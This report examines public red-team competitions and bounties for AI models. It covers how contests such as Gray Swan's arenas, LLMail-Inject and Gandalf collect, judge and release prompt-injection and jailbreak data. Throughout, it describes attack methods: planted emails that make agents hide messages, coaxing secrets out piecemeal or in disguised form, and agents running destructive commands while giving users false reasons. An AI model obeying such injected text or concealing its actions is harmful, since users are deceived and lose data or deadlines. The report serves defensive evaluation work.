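# Public red-team competitions and bounties for AI models: the attack data they yield and the credibility they give evaluators

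## What public red-team competitions and bounties are

In a public red-team competition, an organisation invites outsiders to attack AI systems and ranks or pays them based on their successful attacks. A bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay whoever first finds a specified kind of failure. Both are forms of red teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find out how it fails. Organisers want to measure how well current models resist attack and to collect the attacks as data for later tests and training.

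Red teaming began in military war games and spread to cybersecurity, then to AI, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) outlines. Software companies already paid outsiders to report security flaws through bug bounties. OpenAI started such a programme in April 2023 and had rewarded reports of 409 flaws by March 2026, when it added a separate bounty for safety problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Online games such as Gandalf and Tensor Trust let people attack models for fun. In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted a contest that gave entrants 50 minutes for 21 tasks on models from eight providers (*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, 2023). Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, opened its first contest on 7 September 2024, with 25 models to break and $40,000 in prizes, and 631 people took part. It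 launched a standing platform, the Gray Swan Arena, on 28 October, according to the account it published that day (Gray Swan, 2024). *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) instead dates the Arena from the September contest, and reports its relaunch on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on AI agents.

### The terms

People use "red teaming" loosely. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and their colleagues (2024) reviewed recent industry cases and the research literature and found that the term's meaning was still an open question. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) offers a usable definition of AI red teaming as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a system. That covers both one employee and a crowd of hundreds, so a developer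 who reports only that a model "underwent red teaming" hasn't said who attacked it or for what reward.

The attacks differ in where the attacker's words enter the system. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to break its own rules, such as by answering a question it should refuse. Prompt injection works because applications built on language models combine the developer's trusted instructions and other, untrusted text into one input, and nothing in the model strictly separates them. The injection is direct if the user types instructions that override the developer's, and indirect if the attacker plants them in material the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the user.

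Usage varies here too. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, prefer "prompt attack" for the whole family, because some writers keep "prompt injection" for the indirect kind. Government testers sometimes speak of agent hijacking, as in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government evaluator at NIST. An agent is a program that can act as well as answer: send mail, edit files, buy things.)

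*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example. A user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. One message in the inbox looks like marketing, but its sender has included instructions to mark an email about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent does both and summarizes everything else. Nothing in the reply shows that anything went wrong, and the user misses the deadline.

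A scenario is a prepared setting of this kind, with a model, a task, tools and one harmful outcome to bring about. Dziemian and colleagues described a public competition on the Gray Swan Arena that had 41 scenarios. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which harmful action they had to cause, but they controlled only one piece of text, such as the body of that marketing email. An attempt is one attack sent to one model in one scenario. After each attempt, participants saw what the agent did and chose whether to put the attack forward as a submission.

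A judge then decided whether the attack had worked, and most scenarios used two. The first, a program, checked whether the agent had actually taken the harmful action. The second scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on written criteria, which always included whether the reply concealed the attack. To pass, an attack needed more than 7 on every criterion. After the organisers removed duplicates, the contest had produced 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes from 464 participants. About three in four attempts never went to a judge, so the success rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated from attempts or submissions.

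The evaluator is whoever measures the systems and reports on them. It may be a government institute, a testing company or an academic group, and in large contests several of these tend to work together. Gray Swan ran this contest with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several of the developers whose models were attacked.

### Four arrangements, three questions

Competitions, bounties, closed exercises with hired testers, and fixed benchmarks differ in who may attack the model, what earns money, and who sees the results. Writers on AI safety often fail to distinguish them.

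| Arrangement | Who may attack | What earns money | Who sees the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Nearly any adult who registers | Rank or successful attacks during the contest | The organiser and its partners; the public may get a sample |
| Bounty | Anyone, or applicants whom the payer accepts | A specified failure, for its first finder | The organisation that pays |
| Closed exercise | Staff or contractors | Working time | The employer or client |
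| Fixed benchmark | Nobody new: the user reruns stored attacks | Nothing | Everyone, if its makers publish it |

"Public" in the first row refers mainly to who could enter. Gray Swan's terms, as posted in June 2025, allowed anyone aged 18 or over to register once, except people from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba. Participants had to write their attacks by hand, without scripts or bots, and they granted the company and its partners an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use and share their submissions. After the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). CAISI and the UK institute received everything. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks, all of which had worked against one open-weight model and against none of the closed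 ones.

Bounties have a narrower scope than competitions. OpenAI's safety bounty pays for cases in which an attacker's text takes over an agent and makes it do harm, provided that the behaviour recurs at least half the time. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the programme, along with problems that are easy to find or already widely known. A bounty therefore yields a handful of distinct reports, and once somebody has reported a flaw, nobody is paid to show how many other ways lead to it. A competition keeps collecting attacks after the first success. Its thousands of successful attacks overlap considerably, but they give an evaluator some idea of how often and by what routes a model fails, which a list of paid reports cannot.

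Commercial red-team exercises are usually closed, meaning that the employer or client picks the testers and can suppress the findings. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) comes from Microsoft's own red team, which attacks whole products as a real intruder would and regards this as going beyond safety benchmarks for the model alone. *Organization Matters* (2025) includes interviews with testers at outsourcing firms that other companies hire to examine their systems. *Reality Check* (2025) treats public red teaming as a complement to expert work and suggests events that combine the two.

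In a fixed benchmark, nobody attacks the model live during the test. AgentDojo, built by researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank, and tests whether an agent can do its job when the data it reads contains attacks. Anyone can install and run the copy in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*. Its makers designed it so that others could add attacks, and some have, but the unmodified benchmark sends every model the same stored attack templates.

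### Cases that fit badly

In Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera, players try to get a password out of a model, and an attack counts as successful if the model reveals it. The game has no cash prize, which affects who plays and how hard they try, but it still belongs with the competitions because entry is open and players advance by succeeding. Its data is more open than that of most paid contests, because Pfister and colleagues released 279,000 of the attacks.

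OpenAI's biology bounty, by contrast, is more accurately called a private bounty. It pays for a universal jailbreak (one input that works across a whole set of forbidden questions). The reward began at $25,000, and OpenAI (2026) has since raised it to $50,000. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) admits only vetted applicants and invited testers, and a non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt and finding, which makes it close to a closed exercise.

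Private arenas are easier to mistake for public competitions because they share a brand. Gray Swan also runs arenas for AI developers in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their guardrails. Its chief executive told Kahn that every model on the public Arena has guardrails. The best public contestants can earn invitations to the company's other testing work, so some of the same people may well take part in both. Even so, outsiders cannot see what happened in a private arena, however open the public contest is, and the success rates of the two are not comparable if the models differ in their safeguards.

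Calling a prize a "bounty" doesn't make an event a bounty program either. Gray Swan's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Arena* (2024), which announced that first September contest, offered "bounties" to whoever broke each model first, but the event was plainly a competition, with a start time and a field of entrants. Gray Swan later ran a free contest at DEF CON and gave out the link only on stickers at the conference, so it was open to anyone who attended.

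### Why evaluators want new attacks

A benchmark is much easier to run than a contest, and its results are easier to compare from year to year. But its score only measures resistance to a fixed set of attacks. Developers can train on those attacks, or on similar ones, and the score then rises faster than the model's resistance to different attacks. Real attackers do try different attacks, because they can see whether an attempt worked and revise it.

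CAISI measured this gap on one model. Its staff ran AgentDojo's stock attacks against an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. With red teamers from the UK institute, they then wrote new attacks for that model using a random subset of the tasks in the workspace environment, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The model is long out of date, and its rates don't predict those of current models. The comparison still shows how much a measured success rate can depend on the attacks used, because only the attacks changed. The results don't show whether Anthropic had trained against the stock attacks or whether those attacks were simply weak. In either case, the 11% rate greatly understated the risk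 from a determined attacker.

Defences show the same pattern in more recent work. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed templates with adaptive attacks, which observe the defended system and rewrite the injection accordingly. Defences that let through few of the fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones up to 50% of the time. The adaptive tests ran on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, which probably raises that figure. The result is therefore better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

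OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI trains its releases on attacks from GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack other models, and its newest model now scores above 97% on several indirect-injection benchmarks, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). The improvement may be real, since the same model also failed six times less often than its predecessor of four months earlier on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection. But a test that every good model passes can no longer rank them or show where they still fail, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of stronger injections still got through. NIST also cites a theoretical result that as long as a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour,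 some prompt exists that will trigger it, which is a reason to expect that no list of attacks will be final.

New attacks may not have to come from people. OpenAI rebuilt the arena from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran and had its automated attacker, GPT-Red, target an older model, GPT-5.1, in scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. It reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. These are the company's own figures, but the margin is large, and it undercuts any claim that people are the stronger attackers. It does not refute the narrower argument in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that people who compete against real models and defences give a better idea of how those will fare against real adversaries. Pfister and colleagues add that automatic methods often produce less varied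 attacks, though they wrote before GPT-Red. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red to itself, so an outside evaluator who wants fresh attacks must either build an attacker or recruit a crowd.

Attacks from a contest become less useful for testing over time. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks from their competition. They published the software without most of the attack text, but offered to run the full set on request. Gray Swan says developers train defences on their share of the data, so some of it must be withheld from them to keep the benchmark valid. The company plans to replace the material every quarter, using new scenarios and the latest models.

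## How contest attempts become an attack dataset

Before a participant's attack ends up in a test set, organisers decide what the model is doing when the attack arrives, where the attacker may write, what counts as success, which repeated attacks to discard and who may see the rest. Dziemian and colleagues explain these decisions in unusual detail for their contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Other organisers made some of them differently, so contest totals that look comparable often aren't.

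### Writing the scenarios

The team wrote its 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. In 18 scenarios the agent uses software tools for jobs such as shopping, finance or home automation. In 15 it works on code, and in eight it operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

The harmful action always resembles the work the agent is already doing. For example, a shopping assistant that should post a five-star review posts a one-star review instead, or a coding agent that should fix a bug inserts a backdoor. A model would presumably recognise a foreign instruction more easily if it had nothing to do with the task. Dziemian and colleagues did not vary how closely the harmful action matched the task, so their data can't show how much the resemblance helps an attacker.

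Some of the scenarios are more realistic than others. For the coding scenarios, the organisers copied real open-source projects and opened each conversation with material from the transcripts of real coding tools. In the tool-use scenarios, a language model or prepared answers simulated the tools. The computer-use scenarios ran on small web pages that imitated booking systems, approval queues and moderation dashboards. Attacks succeeded least often against the coding agents, and the organisers suggest that the authentic transcripts may more closely resemble the models' safety training data. If so, some of the difference in attack success between kinds of agent comes from how the organisers built the scenarios.

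The attacker could write in only one spot, which might be the comment field of a product review, a line in a configuration file or an advertisement beside a web page. The organisers fixed everything else. Besides the conversation and their target action, participants saw which tools the agent had already used, though not the tools' full definitions. A real attacker would usually have to find out such details first, for example the ID of the email that the agent should hide. The agent had a single turn to respond, so participants could not adapt an attack halfway through a conversation. These limits make the data narrower but reusable. Two attacks on the same scenario differ only in the attacker's words, and anyone with the software can test a later model by putting the same words in the same spot.

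LLMail-Inject, which researchers mainly from Microsoft organised in 2024 and 2025, gave participants less information and more obstacles. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a simulated assistant that could read a mailbox and send messages. A participant wrote one email to it. In two of the four levels, the assistant read that email only if a search retrieved it from the mailbox. The email then had to get past a defence, such as a classifier trained to spot injections, and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. Participants knew which defence they faced and roughly how it worked, but they never saw the assistant's reply, only which of these stages their email had passed.

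In the first phase, participants sent about 371,000 emails, and 362,000 reached the assistant. The defences missed 180,000 of those, but only 3,000 of the missed emails made the assistant send the right message to the right address. Another 21,400 emails produced that message, but the defences caught them, so the contest counts them as failures even though they worked on the model.

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had no such outer layer, because Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors that place classifiers and filters around their models by default to switch them off. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Gray Swan's chief executive that every model on the public Arena has guardrails, unless he meant what the models learn in training or was referring to later contests. A successful attack in this contest shows that the model was vulnerable, but the commercial product built on it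 might have blocked the same attack.

### Hidden names and live feedback

The contest opened with a pilot wave of four scenarios, followed by two main waves covering the other 37. Participants chose which of the 13 models to attack, but saw them only under random aliases that differed for each participant. The site listed the models alphabetically by alias and preselected the first. Otherwise, many people would probably have chosen the best-known model or one with a reputation as an easy target. Participants were spread fairly evenly, with most models drawing between 130 and 160 attackers. But they could switch models freely, so effort still varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000.

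*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed trial of Gandalf Agent Breaker, a newer game from Lakera, the company behind Gandalf. Players attacked ten imitation AI applications, and the game assigned each player one of seven models at random and kept the player on it. But the 947 players produced 13,920 sessions, and a new session began whenever someone cleared the browser's cache or changed device, so some players may have been assigned more than one model.

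Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena saw the agent's response immediately and could revise an attack before submitting it. The 271,588 attempts therefore include many drafts, while the 67,634 submissions are attacks that participants thought, or at least hoped, had worked. The judges accepted 8,648 of the submissions, or about one in eight.

These totals are slightly ambiguous. Dziemian and colleagues say they excluded the pilot wave from their reported results, but they also say the 8,648 successes span all 41 scenarios. Elsewhere they report just over 240,000 attempts, a lower figure that perhaps omits the pilot.

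### How judges decide, and how they err

The simplest way to prove that an attack worked is to have the model guard a secret. In Gandalf, the player types the password into a separate box, and a correct entry completes the level. Pfister and colleagues prefer this to the common practice of labelling prompts by malicious intent, because a defence can score well on intent by stopping obvious attacks while subtler ones get through. Checking the player's entry also catches leaks in which the password is disguised. If a player gets the model to spell the password backwards, a program that scans the reply may miss it, but the player can reverse the letters and enter the password.

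Even so, using a password to identify successful attacks can label the wrong conversation a success. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at an academic conference on machine-learning security. Teams first built defences around a secret string and then attacked one another's. The organisers accepted 44 of the 72 submitted defences, after testing whether the defended models could still answer ordinary questions.

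To claim a secret, a team had to name the chat in which it had extracted the secret, and that chat was labelled a success. Some teams extracted a secret one character at a time over several chats, so only the last of these has the label. All three winning defences included decoys, so other teams held a secret back to check whether it was real, then opened an empty chat to submit it. Debenedetti and colleagues found both cases rare in a sample and treat them as noise. They couldn't easily correct the labels automatically, because attackers had made the models disguise the secrets to get them past filters. In Gandalf, similarly, the right password proves that a session succeeded but doesn't show which of its prompts extracted the password.

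Where the harm is an action, a program can check for it. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 39 of the 41 scenarios used such a check. It compared the agent's tool call with the expected function and arguments, or looked for a command the agent ran, a file it changed or a page it opened. LLMail-Inject used only a program to decide whether the assistant had sent the required message. These checks need few resources and return the same verdict every time, but a program detects only the outcomes its author foresaw. If an agent does equivalent damage with a different command, the check may well record the attack as a failure. LLMail-Inject's check also ignored whether the assistant told its user about the strange email, which in practice might determine whether the attack did any harm.

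Concealment depends on the agent's wording, so 34 scenarios in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena used a language model as judge, nearly always alongside the program. The judge received a description of the scenario, one to three written criteria and the conversation without the attacker's text. It scored the agent's last turn out of 10 on each criterion, with a short reason. Removing the attacker's text presumably stopped participants from trying to persuade the judge too.

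The pass mark of 7 came from experience with earlier contests, and Dziemian and colleagues say they did not tune it on this data. A score of 7 to 8 counts as success in the judge's printed scoring guides, but the stated rule is that every score must exceed 7. On a strict reading, an attack could score 7 and still fail. A different threshold would have produced a different number of successes from the same agent behaviour.

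The criteria affect which attacks count as successes more than the threshold does. In one scenario, the agent had to run a destructive command and also give the user a false but convincing reason for it. An agent that ran the command without giving a reason would score 2 or 3, so the attack would count as a failure even though the files had been deleted. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about half of those cases also satisfied the model judge, compared with about a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5. The 8,648 successes therefore leave out many attacks that did the damage but failed to hide it or explain it away.

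Gray Swan had set up the judging differently for an earlier and larger contest. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with 44 scenarios and 22 models, and participants could attack either as the user in a conversation or by planting text in material the agent read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that each submission was judged by a program, a panel of three language models deciding by majority, or both. Participants could appeal a rejection a limited number of times a day. A stronger reasoning model reviewed the appeal first, and if it also rejected the attack, the participant could request a review by a person at the UK AI Security Institute.

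The automated judges still accepted attacks they should have rejected. In one scenario, participants had to make an agent write in French, which its instructions forbade. One participant reached the required length by getting it to repeat a single French word, nearly identical to the English one, a hundred times. In another scenario, participants had to make an agent knowingly overcharge for insulin for profit. One participant instead persuaded the agent that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, so ten times the price seemed fair. In scenarios about forbidden text, some participants broke the rules by supplying the text themselves in encoded form, which the judges did not decode.

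Appeals don't correct cases where the judges wrongly accepted an attack, because the person who submitted it has a reason to keep quiet. The human reviewers therefore mostly saw attacks that had been wrongly rejected, and the count of about 62,000 successes is probably too high. Zou and colleagues later ran a stricter model judge over the successes before choosing attacks for their benchmark. That improves the benchmark, but the headline count still uses the original verdicts. When they later replayed attacks on other models, they used yet another judge, a single OpenAI model called o4-mini.

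### From successes to a test set

Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates by computing an MD5 hash of each attack, a short fingerprint that in practice matches only when two texts are identical. When two attacks on the same model in the same scenario had the same hash, the team kept one. This removes exact copies but not near-copies, and it still counts a text twice if someone sent it to two models.

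Repeats can make up a large part of a contest's raw data. LLMail-Inject's 461,640 submissions contained 208,095 distinct prompts, and the 137,063 chats from the SaTML contest opened with only 40,878 distinct messages. For the second phase of LLMail-Inject, the organisers tried to prevent repeats by adding a blocklist that caught first-phase attacks and paraphrases of them. This probably increases variety more than removing duplicates by hash afterwards, but it also makes the two phases harder to compare.

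Some entries in the raw data may not be attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues used a language model to label whether each prompt was a genuine attempt and what general strategy it used. They checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 198. The other two labels were for very indirect attacks that the model had marked as non-attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues then sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which gave 2,679 to use for testing. The cap limits how much of the set comes from attacks on the weakest models. Going by the published success rates, the contest produced roughly 1,700 successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60 against Claude Opus 4.5, or about 28 to one. The benchmark has 344 and 44, or about eight to one. Attacks on the weaker models still dominate, so a new model's overall score will mostly reflect how well it resists them.

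In the 2025 challenge, Zou and colleagues kept up to five attacks that passed the stricter judge for each combination of scenario and model, for a total of 4,700. With 44 scenarios and 22 models, the maximum was 4,840, so nearly every combination supplied its full five. The stricter judge may have removed many individual attacks, but it didn't leave any large group of models or scenarios without successful ones.

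Bazinska and colleagues at Lakera selected the best attacks from their game rather than sampling them. Of the 194,331 attacks they collected, 10,935 scored above 75 out of 100, which counted as a success. They sent each of these to all seven models again and averaged its scores. They then kept the top seven attacks for each of the ten applications at each of three levels of defence. The resulting 210 attacks, about 0.1% of those collected, became the b3 benchmark. Ranking by average favours attacks that work on many models, so an attack that completely breaks one model but fails on the others is unlikely to be included, even if that model is the most widely used.

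### The counts side by side

| Contest | Reported by | Attempts, as counted | Successes | Kept for testing | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Dziemian and colleagues | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 | 2,679 | 95 |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | Zou and colleagues | About 1.8 million attempts | About 62,000 | 4,700 | Examples; the attack set is private |
| Gandalf Agent Breaker (b3) | Bazinska and colleagues | 194,331 unique attacks | 10,935 | 210 | A weaker set, without the best attacks |
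| LLMail-Inject | Abdelnabi and colleagues | 461,640 submissions | About 3,000 past a defence | Subsets of about 29,000 and 3,000 | All |
| SaTML 2024 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 137,063 chats | 5,461 | All | All |
| Gandalf, October to November 2024 | Pfister and colleagues | 279,675 prompts | Recorded by session | All | All except prompts with personal data |

The third column mixes several units. An attempt in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena is one text sent to one model in one scenario. Lakera counts distinct texts. LLMail-Inject's "submissions" correspond to the Arena's attempts, not its submissions, because the program judged every email and participants could not test them privately first. A SaTML chat may contain a whole conversation, and 18% of the chats have more than one message from the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues contrast this with earlier collections, including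 the game Tensor Trust's, which did not record multi-turn conversations. Gandalf's figure counts single prompts, and its 279,675 prompts come from 36,286 sessions, or about eight per session. The released prompts come from a five-week experiment that randomly assigned defences and models, and they are a small fraction of the more than 40 million prompts and password guesses the game has received since May 2023.

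The contests differ just as much in what they count as a success. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the agent must usually take a harmful action and conceal it. In LLMail-Inject, the agent must send a message despite a defence, and at SaTML, the attacker must obtain the correct secret. LLMail-Inject's larger subset of about 29,000 prompts includes attacks that triggered the sending tool but were caught by a defence. There would be no reason to separate these from uncaught attacks in the Arena. Dividing the fourth column by the third gives about 3% for the Arena and 4% for SaTML, but the similarity is a coincidence.

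### Who may see the attacks

Organisers disagree most openly about publication. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks, 3.5% of their benchmark. These attacks had broken Alibaba's open-weight model, Qwen3 VL, but failed on every closed model in the contest. The team withheld most of the benchmark's 276 attacks on Qwen too. Publishing only attacks that failed on the closed models is a sensible guard against misuse, because nobody can use the published texts directly against those commercial models. But an outsider who runs the 95 attacks on the same models should expect nearly all of them to fail. The published set is useful for checking that the software runs and for studying Qwen, but of very little use for assessing the models that most people use.

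In the abstract of their paper on the 2025 challenge, Zou and colleagues say they are releasing the benchmark. In the body, they promise public test cases but a private leaderboard, to limit misuse and to keep developers from overfitting, which means doing well on known attacks without becoming safer against new ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe the resulting dataset as not released. Both accounts can be true if "test cases" means the scenarios, five of which Zou and colleagues print in full.

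Lakera published a large dataset but left out the strongest attacks. Bazinska and colleagues give the same two reasons, misuse and overfitting, and say they were contacting the affected model providers before release so that the providers could patch their models. They report that the average attack in the open data scores 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 for the 210 attacks in the benchmark. Part of that gap exists because they picked the 210 for their high scores. Still, in their checks, attack quality affected the ranking of models more than any other choice they tested, so someone who reruns the benchmark with the public attacks may get a different ranking.

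Abdelnabi and colleagues object to this kind of release. In a revised version of their paper, which cites work from 2026, they write that a rival team released only a subset of the attacks it had itself categorised as lower-quality. They are referring to Lakera's b3 dataset, not to either of the Gray Swan collections. Their description is accurate, and Lakera is open about this, since the public file has the word "weak" in its name.

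The LLMail-Inject organisers release nearly everything: the contest platform, the analysis code, all submissions with their labels, and the defences. The one exception is a commercial text classifier owned by Microsoft, but they publish its results for every submission. They had told participants that submissions would become public, as the SaTML organisers had also done. The release makes LLMail-Inject much easier to check than the other large contests, because anyone can recount the successes, relabel the prompts or test a different defence on the same attacks without asking permission.

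The organisers acknowledge that attackers can use the data too, but they cite the second phase as a sign of its defensive value, because no submission got past all the defences combined when these protected GPT-4o-mini. However, they changed several defences at once between the phases, and they concede that they can't tell how much each change contributed. More importantly, they strengthened the defences with first-phase data that they already held. The result therefore supports collecting attacks and learning from them, which Gray Swan's partners also do in private, but it isn't evidence that the attacks needed to be made public.

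The case for withholding attacks also has a gap. Bazinska and colleagues play down the danger of publication, saying that their attacks are closely fitted to particular applications and lose much of their force elsewhere. If so, publishing the strongest 210 would give a criminal little help, and the better reason to withhold them is to prevent overfitting. Abdelnabi and colleagues, however, show that their attacks, sometimes after rewording, also work on agents with quite different tasks. They present this as a reason to use the dataset for testing, but it is an equally good reason to worry that people will download the dataset to misuse it.

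Overfitting is the harder problem for full release. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend using the data to train models to resist attack, but the prompts a developer trains on are no longer a valid test of its model. They suggest splitting the data by team and phase, so that near-copies of one attack don't land in both the training set and the test set. This helps an honest developer measure progress, but it doesn't protect an outside evaluator, because a developer can train on all the data without saying so.

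A licence offers even less protection. The one Pfister and colleagues attached to the Gandalf data forbids attacks on anyone's system without the owner's consent, but it will do little to stop people who plan such attacks. Gray Swan keeps its attacks secret and offers to run the full benchmark on request. Outsiders can therefore get a score, but they must trust that the attacks are as good as Gray Swan says and that the judge scored them properly.

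## Who takes part and how prizes shape what they submit

The attacks a contest collects depend on who enters and what the organisers reward. The number of entrants ranges from a few hundred to about a million, largely because some contests take much more effort than others. Anyone can try Gandalf for a few minutes, while a serious entrant in a Gray Swan contest may work at it for weeks.

| Contest | People | Attempts | Attempts per person | Prize pool |
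|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, since May 2023 | About 1 million | Over 40 million, including password guesses | About 40 | None |
| Gray Swan's first contest, 2024 | 631 | About 100,000 | About 160 | $40,000 |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | About 900 | $171,800 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 464 | 271,588 | About 585 | $40,000 |

The community of about 15,000 that Kahn reports for Gray Swan is the number of people on the company's Discord channel, which anyone can join without ever attacking a model. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had 464 participants, equal to about 3% of that number.

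### Why they enter

Money can't fully explain why people take part, because most entrants win none. In the 2025 challenge, Gray Swan (2025) paid 161 people, or about 8% of entrants. The ten highest-ranked participants won roughly $53,700 between them, nearly a third of the prize pool, and the most anyone won in the month-long contest was $9,262.

Some entrants are probably also looking for a job. *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (Dziemian, 2024), which announced the first contest, promised winners priority consideration for jobs and internships at Gray Swan. The 2025 challenge offered its top ten fast-tracked interviews at the company and at the UK AI Security Institute. Croft reports in *Agent Red-Teaming* that Gray Swan had hired or contracted more than fourteen Arena winners. The company also runs weekly practice contests, which Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* presents as training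 for the larger competitions and as a way to build a public record that leads to paid security work.

Other people come to learn or for the company. *Gray Swan AI*, one contestant's account of the 2024 event, describes surprising camaraderie among people supposedly there for the bounty. All this is weaker evidence about motives than a survey of entrants would be, because it shows only what organisers offer and what one participant enjoyed.

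Entrants also include both experts and beginners. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* credits "expert red-teamers" with the 1.8 million attacks in the 2025 contest, but the contest also reserved $5,000 for newcomers, with $100 for each of the first 50 to break a model.

### What each prize rule pays for

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* describes five prize schemes in the 2025 pool. Half the money, $86,000, went to leaderboard prizes for the most successes, in individual weeks and overall. Another $45,000 went to participants in proportion to their successes. First breaks accounted for $25,800, with $300 for the first person to achieve every target behaviour of a given week on a given model. The newcomers' prizes totalled $5,000. The last $10,000 rewarded people who found over-refusals, where a model turns down a harmless request. About three-quarters of the pool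 therefore depended on how many successes a person had.

Speed mattered more than this division suggests. The five highest-ranked participants all finished with 924 successes, which equals 44 behaviours on 21 models, so they had probably broken everything that counted. Their success counts therefore don't indicate who was the better attacker, and only their times separated them in the ranking. Their total winnings ranged from $3,659 to $9,262. The final ranking accounts for at most $1,000 of that difference, and the rest came from other prizes, some of which also went to the fastest participants.

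The 2024 contest announcement set entrants the goal of breaking as many models as possible, as quickly as possible. The contestant describes everyone racing at the start to collect the first-break prizes, on subjects that many of them did not usually work on. A first-break prize gives people a reason to start with attacks they already know. Organisers learn early which models can be broken quickly, but once someone has claimed the prize, nobody else can earn it by finding a better attack on the same model.

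HackAPrompt, a contest that Sander Schulhoff and colleagues ran in 2023, gave more points for harder levels and for shorter prompts, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Participants who had already solved a level could therefore raise their score by shortening the same attack and resubmitting it. This rule helps to find the shortest prompt that will break a model, but it probably fills the data with ever shorter versions of the same prompt. Real attackers rarely need to keep their prompts short, so the lengths of these attacks are not a good guide to the lengths of real ones.

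Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest gave more credit for difficult problems. Each combination of scenario, model and defence was a separate level, and teams competed to solve as many as they could. They earned bonus points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving one that few others had, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). The bonus for rarely solved levels is useful to an evaluator because it draws effort towards the strongest defences, where successes are scarce. But only the top four teams won money, from $4,000 down to $1,000, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024), so a team in tenth place with no hope of catching up had little financial reason to keep trying.

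Even a tie-break rule can affect the data. GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, does not penalize failed attempts in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, but it breaks ties in favor of the participant with the higher ratio of successes to submissions. Cautious entrants may then hold back attacks they doubt will work, which would raise the contest's success rate per submission without any change in the models.

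### Why paying per success produces near-copies

If a competition pays for each success and has no other rule, a participant has found the easiest way to earn more once a text breaks one model in one scenario: send the same text again, perhaps with a word changed in case the organiser rejects exact copies. Gray Swan's 2025 rules give the example of $15,000 shared among 3,000 successes, or $5 each.

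The 2025 rules prevented this by counting only one success per participant for each combination of model and behaviour. But participants could still reuse the text on another model, or replace its harmful action with the one the next scenario required, and each new combination counted. A template that worked on nine models in 21 scenarios could produce up to 189 successes, worth $945 at that price. A second, quite different attack on a combination the participant had already broken would earn nothing.

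It makes sense for an evaluator to pay a participant for showing that an attack works across many models and tasks, because that is a more serious finding than an attack that works once. But the resulting successes are not independent discoveries, so 189 successes in a dataset may all use the same idea.

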